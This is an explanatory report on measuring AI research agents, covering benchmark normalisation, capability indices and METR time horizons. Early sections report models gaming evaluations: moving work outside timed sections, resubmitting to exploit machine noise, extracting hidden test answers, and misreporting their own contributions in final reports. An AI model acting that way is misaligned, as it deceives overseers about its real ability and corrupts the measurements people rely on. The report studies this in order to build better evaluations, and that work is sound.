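Some uses of prior knowledge deserve full credit. Fable 5's main improvement to the CIFAR-10 record was to train on shrunken images before switching to full-sized ones. People had long done this in speedruns on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but not in the public CIFAR-10 contest. Four of Fable 5's five runs used some form of the idea. Opus 4.8 also came up with the idea, but wrongly recalled that an existing program already used it, and never tried it.

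### A record and rule-breaking in the same runs

Fable 5 cut the CIFAR-10 record from 1.978 seconds to 1.828, an improvement of 7.6%, with no internet access and a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve on the record. The scoring program had initially measured Fable 5's improvement as 22.0%. The researchers got the 7.6% figure by removing the disallowed changes from its best run and timing the remaining program 200 times.

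All three models tried to change what the test measured, and Fable 5 did so most persistently. For example, it moved work outside the timed part of the run. It also resubmitted essentially the same program many times to try to get a faster machine, which is deliberate selection on noise. In its notes, it called only real speed-ups "genuine", so it apparently distinguished them from the rest, though it didn't seem to regard the rest as cheating. In one of its final reports, it claimed credit for features already in its starting program. The write-ups in InnovationEval were similarly misleading.

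Fable 5 often turned to these shortcuts after it had declared its work finished and the scaffold had prompted it to continue. Similar prompts had helped agents make real progress in the NanoGPT speedrun and on the Riemann hypothesis. But once an agent has run out of legitimate ideas, pressure to keep improving a number can lead it to take shortcuts.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In the CIFAR-10 study, the researchers could undo each disallowed change and time the program again. METR could not do this when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because it scored each attempt as a success or a failure. A model's time horizon is the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. In some runs it obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

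| How METR treated the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Dropped from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheating runs. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if the evaluator drops the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success, so the scoring choice moves the task from well below the 50% line to well above it. Dropping the runs assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in its honest runs, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

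The long tasks matter most for a model this strong, but only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

The choice also affects how the model compares with its competitors. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a figure of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. METR called none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated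 AI research and development. OpenAI had supplied those scores and had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

The estimates of 11.3 and 71 hours also depend on how well METR detects cheating. If a model hid its cheating better, more of its cheating runs would count as honest successes, and the standard method would give it a higher score. METR adds that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the same model might get a different estimate with clearer instructions.

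### Whether a disallowed shortcut shows ability

Evaluators could reasonably count some cheating as evidence of capability. Finding and exploiting a flaw in a test may require a model to understand unfamiliar software, work out how the grader operates and write code that takes advantage of it. People who worry about AI systems escaping control have good reason to want a record of those skills. Counting every cheating run as a failure can also hide ordinary ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. NIST, the US standards institute, cites experiments on deliberately impossible versions of common benchmarks, in which more capable models generally cheated more.

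The case against counting the shortcut as a success is that it shows a different ability from the one the test is supposed to measure. A time horizon depends on longer tasks being harder. Exploiting a flawed grader may take the same few minutes whether the task would take a person one hour or 40, so success on the longer task no longer shows that the model can do 40 hours of work. Many research problems also have no hidden answer to find, so an agent that is very good at extracting answers from graders could still be no use to someone who needs a better training method.

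For that reason, NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the model violated the evaluator's intent, even if it broke no written rule and could not have known better. This avoids having to guess what the model understood, but it doesn't settle every case. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), agents on one RE-Bench task wrote code to read answers that they wrongly assumed were available. The attempt could not have raised the score, but METR counted it as reward hacking because it looked like a habit from training.

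Srikanth and colleagues tested for reward hacking by outcomes alone. Agents wrote faster versions of small graphics-processor programs, and the researchers inserted these into real training runs. They counted a program as reward hacking if it had seemed at least slightly faster but then crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in the training run. The rate was 55% for the original research agent and 32% for the final rewritten one. This test measures what a user would care about, but it also counts programs written without any cheating that happen not to work well elsewhere.

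The best solution is to report the shortcut separately, fix the flaw and run the task again. If the model then succeeds, the evaluator has direct evidence of the ability that was in doubt. Without a rerun, counting the run as a failure is reasonable for anyone who wants to know what the agent will deliver unsupervised, but it gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

### Scores that are too low

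A weak scaffold can easily cause under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out what a model can do. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Srikanth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, scored 1,858 in their improved scaffold, while Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the original one. The gap is only about twice its standard error, and 48 runs with the original scaffold ended early because its prompts had grown too long for the model. But an evaluator who tested Fable 5 only in that scaffold would have badly underestimated it.

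Repeated bugs can waste a budget in the same way. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes agents that had the knowledge to use good modelling techniques but never did, because they kept hitting the same software errors. A helper that fixed these errors let the agents build more sophisticated solutions. The effect on scores was less clear. In a contest on cirrhosis data, the average error over ten runs fell from 0.394 to 0.384 with the helper, but one very bad run without it accounted for almost all of the difference.

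Tight limits on actions and tests probably lowered the scores on MLS-Bench. Lyu and colleagues allowed their five main models 20 actions and three tests per task. Opus 4.6 averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 on its final submission. The best human methods averaged 42.6, so Opus 4.6 closed more than half of the gap with two further tests. The ten additional models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, got only one test each, so their scores may be a poor guide to what they could have done with more.

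More resources do not always help, however. On a difficult deep learning task, agents with much larger budgets still did worse than the best human method. When an evolutionary search had access to two of a task's three settings, its scores on those two held steady or improved, but its score on the hidden one fell. The benchmark's strict rules also seem to have done less harm than one might expect, since agents allowed to edit more of the code did no better and often made irrelevant changes.

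Strict controls can lead evaluators to underestimate a scaffold. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened in FML-bench, where they removed each scaffold's own code editor and extra tools. Evaluators can guard against this by trying several scaffolds and budgets, but reporting only the best result again lets chance inflate the score. If six equally good scaffolds each have a standard error of 0.010, the highest score will be about 0.013 too high on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another.

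## Turning unlike scores into one benchmark average

Most benchmark scores are averages over many tasks, and the method of averaging can decide which agent comes first. Suppose that agents A and B both attempt two tasks:

| Task | Starting solution | Reference solution | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: lower a model's error rate | 10% | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| 2: make a program faster | 100 s | 50 s | 80 s | 25 s |

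When raw scores are averaged, the ranking can depend on the units. Lower is better on both tasks, and the raw averages are 40.5 for A and 15 for B, which puts B ahead. Recording Task 2 in minutes instead of seconds changes the averages to 1.2 and 2.7 and puts A ahead, although neither agent's performance has changed. Many benchmarks also mix measures that fall as results improve, such as seconds and loss, with measures that rise, such as accuracy.

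Evaluators therefore normalise each raw score by placing it on a scale between fixed points called anchors. An anchor could be the starting solution, the best published result or the worst result by any agent.

### A straight line between two anchors

RE-Bench gives the starting solution a score of 0 and the reference solution a score of 1. With a straight line between these anchors, the formula is:

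normalised score = (result − start) / (reference − start)

A scores (1 − 10)/(5 − 10) = 1.8 on Task 1 and 0.4 on Task 2, for an average of 1.10. B scores 1.0 and 1.5, for an average of 1.25. The units cancel, so it no longer matters whether someone records minutes or seconds, or error or accuracy.

A linear scale treats every second saved as equally valuable, which is reasonable for a company that pays for computing by the second. It is less suitable for error rates. Going from 10% to 5% removes five errors per hundred answers, and going from 5% to 1% removes only four, but the second improvement may be much harder to make and may matter more to users.

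### Logarithms and ratios

For AIRS-Bench, Lupidi and colleagues take the logarithm of each result's distance from the best possible one, such as 100% accuracy or zero error. They give 0 to the worst result by any tested agent and 1 to the best published result. On this scale, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy counts as much as going from 90% to 99%, because each step cuts the errors tenfold.

Suppose the worst result on each task in the example equals the starting solution, and the optimum is zero. A then scores log(10/1)/log(10/5) = 3.32 on Task 1 and 0.32 on Task 2, for an average of 1.82. B scores 1 and 2, for an average of 1.50. This reverses the earlier order and puts A ahead of B, because the log scale gives A far more credit for cutting the error on Task 1 tenfold.

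The transform makes a large difference to real results too. On one AIRS-Bench task, an agent raised accuracy from the published 90.5% to 93.1%, cutting errors by 27%. On another, an agent cut the published forecasting error by 2.7%, from 1.185 to 1.153. Both results beat the human record, but the first gain is about 12 times as large as the second when measured in logarithms, before scaling by the anchors.

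The log scale also depends on knowing the true optimum. If 3% of the test labels are wrong, a good model will probably reach only about 97%. Going from 95% to 96% then halves the real distance to the optimum, but the formula uses the distance to 100%, which falls by only a fifth, from 5 points to 4.

Garikaparthi and colleagues use a simpler rule in ResearchGym. They divide the agent's score by the score of the paper's withheld method, so 1 means the agent matched it. If lower is better, evaluators have to invert the ratio, as *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility* (2026) does. A then scores 5 on Task 1 and 0.625 on Task 2, for an average of 2.81, ahead of B's 1.50. But if the evaluator reports the same Task 1 result as 99% accuracy instead of 1% error, A's score there falls to 99/95 = 1.04 and its average to 0.83, which puts it behind B, still at 1.50.

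*NatureBench* uses the relative gap, which is the difference between the agent's result and the published one, divided by the size of the published one. A match scores 0, and better results score above 0. When lower is better, the gap can't exceed +1, because an error rate can't fall below zero, but it has no lower limit. If the published error is 0.1% and the agent's is 2%, the gap is −19.

A few such tasks can determine the average. Claude Opus 4.7 had a median gap of −0.007 on NatureBench, the best of the 12 models, but a mean gap of −4.54. Opus 4.6 had a worse median, −0.061, and matched fewer published results, but it had the best mean, −2.02. NatureBench checked every extreme score and found no faulty tasks. It ranks models by how often they match or clearly beat the published result, uses the median as a secondary summary, and gives the mean only for completeness.

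### Dividing by the full range

In FML-bench, Zou and colleagues divide each gain by the measure's full range, such as 0 to 100% for accuracy, so the benchmark needs no reference solution. On Task 1, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.05.

Runtime has no worst possible value, so the evaluator has to choose one for Task 2. If the evaluator uses the program's time limit and that limit is 1,000 seconds, B has the higher average, at 0.063 against 0.055 for A. If the limit is one hour, A has the higher average, at 0.048 against 0.035 for B. A longer limit shrinks every gain on Task 2, which lowers that task's weight in the average.

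### Arithmetic and geometric means

For MLS-Bench, Lyu and colleagues give 0 to the worst human baseline and 0.5 to the best, leaving the upper half of the scale for agents that beat every human method. If the measure has a best possible value, that value scores 1. A power curve connects the three points:

score = ((result − worst) / (best possible − worst))^γ

The value of γ is chosen so that the best baseline scores exactly 0.5. If that baseline is halfway between the start and perfection, as in both example tasks, γ is 1 and the curve is a straight line. A scores 0.90 and 0.20 on the two tasks, and B scores 0.50 and 0.75.

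The curve is very steep if the best baseline is already close to perfect. For example, if the human methods have accuracies from 90% to 99%, γ is about 6.6. An agent with 99.5% accuracy then scores 0.71, while an agent with 94.5%, halfway between the worst and best human methods, scores only 0.005.

Lyu and colleagues then combine the settings within each task, such as different datasets, using the geometric mean, which is the Kth root of the product of K scores. If Tasks 1 and 2 were two settings of one task, A would score √(0.90 × 0.20) = 0.42 and B √(0.50 × 0.75) = 0.61. The arithmetic means are much closer, at 0.55 and 0.63. A score of zero in any setting makes the whole task score zero. This rule suits a test of general methods, but it would be a poor way to average unrelated tasks, where failing one is little evidence of performance on the others.

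Combining scores across settings by geometric mean also explains why the best human methods average 42.6 on MLS-Bench's 100-point scale and not 50. A method that scores 0.5 in one setting may score only 0.3 in another, where a different human method is best. The geometric mean of those two scores is √(0.5 × 0.3), or about 0.39.

When evaluators average ratios to a reference score, using geometric means also keeps the relative gap between systems the same if the reference changes. Under ResearchGym's rule, with both ratios inverted, the geometric mean is 1.77 for A and 1.41 for B. If the reference error on Task 1 were 1% instead of 5%, both means would fall by the same factor, and A would still be 25% ahead. With arithmetic means, the same change would put B ahead, by 1.10 to 0.81.

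### Win rates

Evaluators can avoid anchors by counting how often each agent beats the others. A wins Task 1 and B wins Task 2, so they tie. Win rates depend only on the order of the results, so they stay the same whether times are in seconds, minutes or logarithms, but they also count a tiny win as much as a huge one.

On FML-bench, AIDE's average improvement is 0.178, compared with 0.151 for OpenEvolve, an evolutionary search. But in a comparison of seven agents, OpenEvolve has the higher win rate, at 52.8% to AIDE's 49.4%. Without a single privacy task, on which AIDE scored 0.530 and OpenEvolve 0.032, their average improvements are almost equal.

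Lupidi and colleagues turn pairwise wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and enter the published human results as an extra player. The human results are rated 1,674 and the best agent 1,146. This 528-point gap means that the human results should beat the best agent in about 95% of comparisons, but the ratings don't measure by how much.

The table applies each rule to the two example tasks. In the formulas, s is the agent's result, and lower is better.

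| Rule | Score on one task | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with RE-Bench's anchors | (start − s) / (start − reference) | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| AIRS-Bench | log(worst / s) / log(worst / reference) | 1.82 | 1.50 |
| ResearchGym, inverted | reference / s | 2.81 | 1.50 |
| NatureBench | (reference − s) / reference | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| FML-bench, one-hour limit | (start − s) / full range | 0.048 | 0.035 |
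| MLS-Bench, geometric mean | ((worst − s) / worst)^γ | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Win rate | 1 for a win, 0 for a loss | 50% | 50% |

### Results beyond the anchors

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents tune the settings of machine learning experiments. It uses the linear formula but limits each score to between −1 and 1, because a small gap between the anchors can produce extreme scores. If the starting accuracy is 90.0% and the reference is 90.1%, an agent that ends at 89% would score −10 without the limit.

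In the example, an upper limit of 1 lowers A's average to 0.70 and B's to 1.00. A gets no credit for cutting errors from 5% to 1%, and B gets none for halving the reference runtime. The cap is sensible if the reference is as good as anyone needs. But if agents beat most references, as they did on REE, a capped average can hardly distinguish an agent that narrowly beats them from one that beats them by a wide margin.

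A gradual limit keeps some of that information. For measures with no best possible value, Lyu and colleagues use a curve that turns a linear score of 1 into 0.5, 2 into 0.8 and 3 into 0.93. Further gains always raise the score, but by less and less.

Lower limits on scores matter too. Zou and colleagues set losses to zero, so an agent that makes a method worse scores the same as one that leaves it alone. Using an absolute value would be worse. *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral* (2026) shows that an unsigned gap makes a program's improvement on a fixed reference look like a shortfall. With an unsigned gap, B's 25 seconds on Task 2 would count the same as 75 seconds, because both are 25 seconds from the reference.

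### Failed runs

AIRS-Bench gives a failed run 0, the same as the worst valid result, so an agent that fails half the time and otherwise scores 0.8 has the same average as one that always scores 0.4. Someone who can run an agent several times and keep the best result would prefer the first agent, while someone with only one attempt might prefer the second. Lupidi and colleagues therefore also report how often each agent submits a valid solution. The most reliable agent did so in 91% of runs but came fifth on average score.

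NatureBench gives a failed run a gap of −1, which can be better than the gap for a valid run. GPT-5.5 had no valid score on 14 of the 90 tasks, 13 of them because a judge had rejected its submission as a shortcut. Its mean gap was −3.14 on the 76 tasks with valid scores, and including the failures at the −1 penalty raised it to −2.81. With the match rate, a failure is never better than a valid result.

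### Weights

When every task has equal weight, fields with more tasks count for more in the average. AgentHPOBench has seven time-series tasks and two graph tasks. GLM-5.1 averages 0.080 over all 30 tasks. If each of the seven fields counts equally, its average falls to −0.063, because it has the lowest possible score on both graph tasks. This is slightly below the −0.059 of Gemma2-2B, a far smaller model.

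MLS-Bench instead gives each of its 12 fields equal weight in the average. Trustworthy learning, with eight tasks, counts as much as language models, with 18, so each trustworthy-learning task has 2.25 times the weight of a language-model task. Neither choice is wrong, but weighting fields equally makes the result depend on how the designers grouped tasks into fields.

Tasks can also influence an average unequally even when they are weighted equally. On FML-bench, the first version of AI Scientist scored 0.968 on a task about making a model forget part of its training data, and 0.006 on one about recognising objects in unfamiliar kinds of image. The first task supplies about 41% of the system's average over 18 tasks.

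Evaluators may also have to weight different moments in a run. *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives 70% of the weight to the quality of the best solution so far, averaged over the run, and 30% to the quality of the final one. If two agents both end at 0.8, one that gets there at once scores 0.80, while one that improves steadily from zero scores about 0.52. This weighting is useful when each experiment is expensive, but it penalises slow starters even if only the final result matters.

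### Anchors that depend on other agents

AIRS-Bench's lower anchor is the worst result by any tested agent, so a new agent can change everyone's score. In the example, A led on the log scale by 1.82 to 1.50. If a third agent joins and has an error rate of 40% on Task 1, A's score on that task falls from 3.32 to 1.77 while B's stays at 1. A's average then drops to 1.05 and B takes the lead, even though neither agent has run again.

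Win rates have a similar weakness because they depend on which agents are compared. Among the first six agents on FML-bench, AI Scientist v2 led Autoresearch by 58.5% to 57.4%. When Zou and colleagues added a seventh agent, the two tied at 56.2%.

Evaluators can freeze the anchors so that new entrants can't move them. *RECOB* (2026), a benchmark for planning experiments in chemistry and materials science, fixes its anchors at the best and worst results in 2,800 runs by ten algorithms. The anchors still depend on which algorithms the researchers chose.

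Developers sometimes move an anchor on purpose. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an upper anchor set by a stronger model, which the developers replaced with better ones as their own model improved. This keeps the target useful, but they note that averages are comparable only if they use the same references. If the reference runtime on Task 2 changed from 50 seconds to 20, B's linear score would fall from 1.5 to 0.94 with no change in its program.

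The same caution applies to progress on AIRS-Bench, where the best average was 0.402 in February 2026. In August, *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reported 0.729 for an agent that runs small pilot experiments before choosing which program to test in full. The two averages are on the same scale only if both use the same worst results as anchors.

### What a score of 0.5 means

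Suppose that a task's starting accuracy is 80%, which is also the worst result by any agent or human baseline, and that the reference is 90%. The accuracy needed for a score of 0.5 depends on the rule:

| Rule | Accuracy needed for 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Linear, with RE-Bench's anchors | 85% |
| AIRS-Bench | 85.9% |
| MLS-Bench | 90% |
| ResearchGym | 45% |
| FML-bench | Impossible: 100% accuracy scores 0.20 |
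| NatureBench | Impossible: 100% accuracy scores 0.11 |

A score of 0.5 on MLS-Bench means an agent matched the best human method, but under ResearchGym's rule it means the agent made the starting solution much worse. Averages of 0.19 on FML-bench and 0.40 on AIRS-Bench therefore don't show that agents did twice as well on AIRS-Bench.

The same average can mean different things on two benchmarks that use the same formula, because some references are much harder to approach than others. An average of 0.5 could also come from an agent that gets halfway to the reference on every task, or from one that matches the reference on half the tasks and scores zero on the rest.

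### One summary or several

A single summary, chosen in advance, makes it harder for developers to pick the ranking that suits them. AIRS-Bench has three summaries, and a different agent leads on each. A gpt-oss-120b agent has the highest average, an o3-mini agent has the highest Elo rating among the agents, and an agent using Meta's CWM model submits valid solutions most often. If the benchmark's designers don't name a main measure, all three developers can claim first place. A company that wants to set a safety threshold also needs one number to compare with the threshold.

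Several summaries are useful because each can show something the others miss. Huai and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 in their own scaffold and in OpenAI's. Their scaffold had the higher average normalised score (0.305 against 0.266), but OpenAI's beat the starting result on more tasks (70.0% against 66.7%) and came closer to the reference by the ratio measure. Their scaffold therefore seems to have produced larger gains on fewer tasks, which neither the average nor the win count would show alone. Foster and colleagues add another summary, the probability that a random run of one method beats a random run of another on a random task.

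The choice of formula for summarising scores hardly matters when one method wins almost everywhere. In *Budget-Aware LLM Discovery via Cost-Calibrated Frontier Utility*, the proposed search method had the best normalised score over the whole budget in 15 of 16 combinations of benchmark and model, and its rankings at fixed budgets did not change when raw scores were used.

Evaluators can get most of both benefits by naming one main summary before the test and publishing the raw result for every task. Readers can then try other anchors and weights, or skip the average if they have a particular use in mind. They would choose agent A if they need fewer errors, or B if they need a faster program.

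## Linking different benchmarks on one scale of capability

An average can only be used to compare agents that attempted the same tasks, and agents tested on different benchmarks mostly haven't. Developers test each new model on whatever benchmarks are current when it comes out. No single test covers the whole period over which people want to measure progress, because old tests such as MMLU can't distinguish between new models, and old models would all score near zero on new tests such as REE.

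A latent scale avoids this problem by inferring a single number for each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks. Exam boards use a similar method, item response theory, to compare students who answered different questions. The best-known scale of this kind for AI models is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method.

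### How a shared model links two benchmarks

The method assumes that every score follows one formula:

expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope is steep if the questions are all about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then lets a model answer many more of them.

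Suppose three models have these scores on two benchmarks:

| | Old benchmark | New benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50% | No score |
| Model 2 | 88% | 12% |
| Model 3 | No score | 50% |

Let both slopes be 1 and the old benchmark's difficulty be 0. Model 1 scored 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0. Model 2 scored 88%, and ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so its capability is 2. Model 2 scored only 12% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 2 below that benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 4. Model 3 scored 50% on the new benchmark, so its capability is 4.

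Model 1 was tested only on the old benchmark and Model 3 only on the new one, but Model 2 was tested on both, so all three can be placed on one scale. The fit predicts that Model 3 would score 98% on the old benchmark and Model 1 would score 2% on the new one, which anyone with access to the models could check.

However, the answer depends on the slopes. If the new benchmark's slope is 2, Model 2's 12% puts it only 1 below the difficulty, and Model 3's capability falls from 4 to 3. One shared model's score can't determine both the new benchmark's difficulty and its slope. Two shared models would be enough to determine both, but testing whether the curve fits would take at least three.

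A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. The index has since moved to a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each capability. According to *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026), this gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets people compare models directly.

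### Why the unit is a convention

Take the example again, multiply every capability and difficulty by 10, add 100, and divide both slopes by 10. Model 2 now has a capability of 120 and the new benchmark a difficulty of 140. Since 0.1 × (120 − 140) = −2, the expected score is still 12%. In general, for any stretch k and shift m:

(slope/k) × ((k × capability + m) − (k × difficulty + m)) = slope × (capability − difficulty)

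Benchmark scores can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its unit, so researchers have to choose both. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. In the published index, Epoch AI instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ratios of scores are meaningless on such a scale. GPT-5 is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the published index. On the paper's scale, GPT-5 scores 2.65 and the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet score 1.81 and 1.97, which would make GPT-5 46% or 35% higher. Ratios of gaps are the same on both scales, so a 10-point gap on the index is still half the size of a 20-point gap after both are converted to the paper's scale.

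Time horizons give the points a more concrete meaning. Epoch AI estimated that, when the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would then correspond to four doublings, or a time horizon 16 times as long.

A model's value can shift slightly when other models' scores are added, because the method fits all the values jointly. If a developer splits one benchmark into two similar halves, its questions count about twice as much as before. Ho and colleagues also think that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Few models have done well on them, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, where they contain little information about how much more capable a model would have to be to score 50%.

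### What a single number hides

A single number can reasonably summarise a model's capability only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. Epoch AI checked this with rank correlations, which equal 1 if two benchmarks rank the models identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A coding score therefore predicts how models rank on a maths test nearly as well as another maths score does.

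Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any model from 2025 beats almost any model from 2019 at almost everything, so scores on two benchmarks that cover those six years will correlate even if the skills they test are unrelated among models released in the same month. Epoch AI acknowledges this effect and notes that some pairs of benchmarks had as few as five models in common. The correlations therefore support using a single number to describe progress over years more than they support using it to choose between two current models.

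The errors of the fit differ between companies. Claude models tend to do better than their capability predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models tend to beat the prediction on GeoBench. Another analysis of essentially the same data found a second factor, labelled "Claudiness", that combines strong coding with weak vision and maths. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for areas such as maths and software, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general score despite being very capable in its field.

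A single scale works even less well when it includes people as well as AI models, because no ordering of tasks by difficulty fits them all. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern.

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the index with four abilities for each test-taker instead of one. Each benchmark weights the four differently, and a strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers also added human results, from average people up to committees of experts. In most runs of the fit, the leading models scored above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above average people but below experts. On long agentic tasks, which draw on the ability closest to standalone research, the models were about level with skilled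 generalists in the summer of 2026.

These positions depend heavily on assumptions. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for each set of four abilities. The fit didn't produce a single set of abilities until they required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that each new model in a family would probably improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups lower on agentic tasks, so low that models would soon pass all of them. The human results for that ability come from only a handful of measurements. On the fourth ability, answering older kinds of exam question, people came out ahead of the leading models mainly because nobody had run current models on those tests.

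Describing models by four abilities is more realistic than describing them by one, but there is too little data to estimate all four well. For tracking broad trends, a single score is probably the better choice for now, as long as nobody uses it to rank models at a particular kind of work.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, comes from the same kind of curve. But METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take instead of inferring it from the models' scores. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, set out how METR estimates the horizon:

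1. Software engineers attempt each task, typically about four times in total. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of one hour and four hours give a task length of two hours.
2. For 29% of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were otherwise unusable, and an expert's estimate replaces them.
3. The model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
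4. A logistic regression fits the model's chance of success, p, to the human time, t.
5. The horizon is the value of t at which the fitted p is 50%.

The curve in step 4 is:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

A more capable model has a larger a, and b measures how sharply success falls each time task length doubles. Setting p to 50% makes the left side zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b). With a = 3.6, b = 0.6 and t in minutes, the horizon is 2^6, or 64 minutes. This model would complete 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks that take just over four hours. Its 80% horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, would be about 13 minutes.

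The right side equals b × (log₂(horizon) − log₂(t)). This is again slope × (capability − difficulty), with the logarithm of the horizon as capability and the logarithm of human time as difficulty.

The calculation doesn't use the time the model takes, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the model can do everything people do in 12 hours, because the tasks are mostly software problems that a program can score.

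### Turning open-ended scores into passes

Fitting a logistic curve requires each attempt to be classed as a success or a failure, but the RE-Bench tasks in METR's suite are open-ended. METR therefore chose a threshold for each task to represent human performance and counted an attempt as a success if it reached that threshold. It treated each of these tasks as eight hours long.

Reducing each score to a pass or fail loses a lot of information. If the threshold is 0.5, an agent that scores 0.49 fails, while agents that score 0.51 and 1.8 count as equally successful. The choice of threshold also changes the success rate. The five attempts used earlier to illustrate best-of-k scored 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so two succeed with a threshold of 0.3 but only one with a threshold of 0.5. Raising the threshold makes the task harder but leaves its nominal length at eight hours, which lowers the estimated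 horizon.

Evaluators could instead measure how long experts take to reach each score threshold. If experts typically reach a score of 0.3 after three hours and 0.6 after eight, evaluators could treat these as two tasks of different lengths and use more of the information in each score. But the two results would be far from independent because they come from the same attempts, and timing the earlier threshold would require reliable records of how people's scores rose over time.

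### The doubling time depends on the tasks

The horizon is best known as a way to estimate how fast AI is improving, expressed as the time the longest measured horizon takes to double. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January 2026, the estimated trend changed even though most of the models stayed the same. The last column of the table shows the yearly growth that each doubling time implies.

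| Suite and period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks, from 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 170 tasks, from 2023 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| 228 tasks, from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 170 tasks, from 2024 | 109 days | 10-fold |
| 228 tasks, from 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

With the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Because GPT-4 is the older model, these changes make the line steeper. METR had no rigid rule for selecting the added tasks, so it thinks they probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

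In the update of 20 November 2026, which added much longer tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth in a year. This is well within the range of the earlier estimates, so we cannot conclude much from its difference from any one of them.

The update also uses an index called the MCI to combine different kinds of results. A suite needs such an index once it includes tasks that have neither a pass mark nor a natural length. For example, if experts rate an AI's experimental design as mediocre, that rating has no obvious equivalent in hours. An index can still place the rating on a common scale, provided that the same models also took the other tests, but the scale is no longer in human hours, the unit that made time horizons easy to understand. Refitting the index with each kind of task left out in turn is a useful check. If the order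 of the models changes a lot, the index is averaging over separate skills.

### How well the horizons hold up

Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI models rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. They found that difficulty did rise steadily over most of the range, but hardly rose at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

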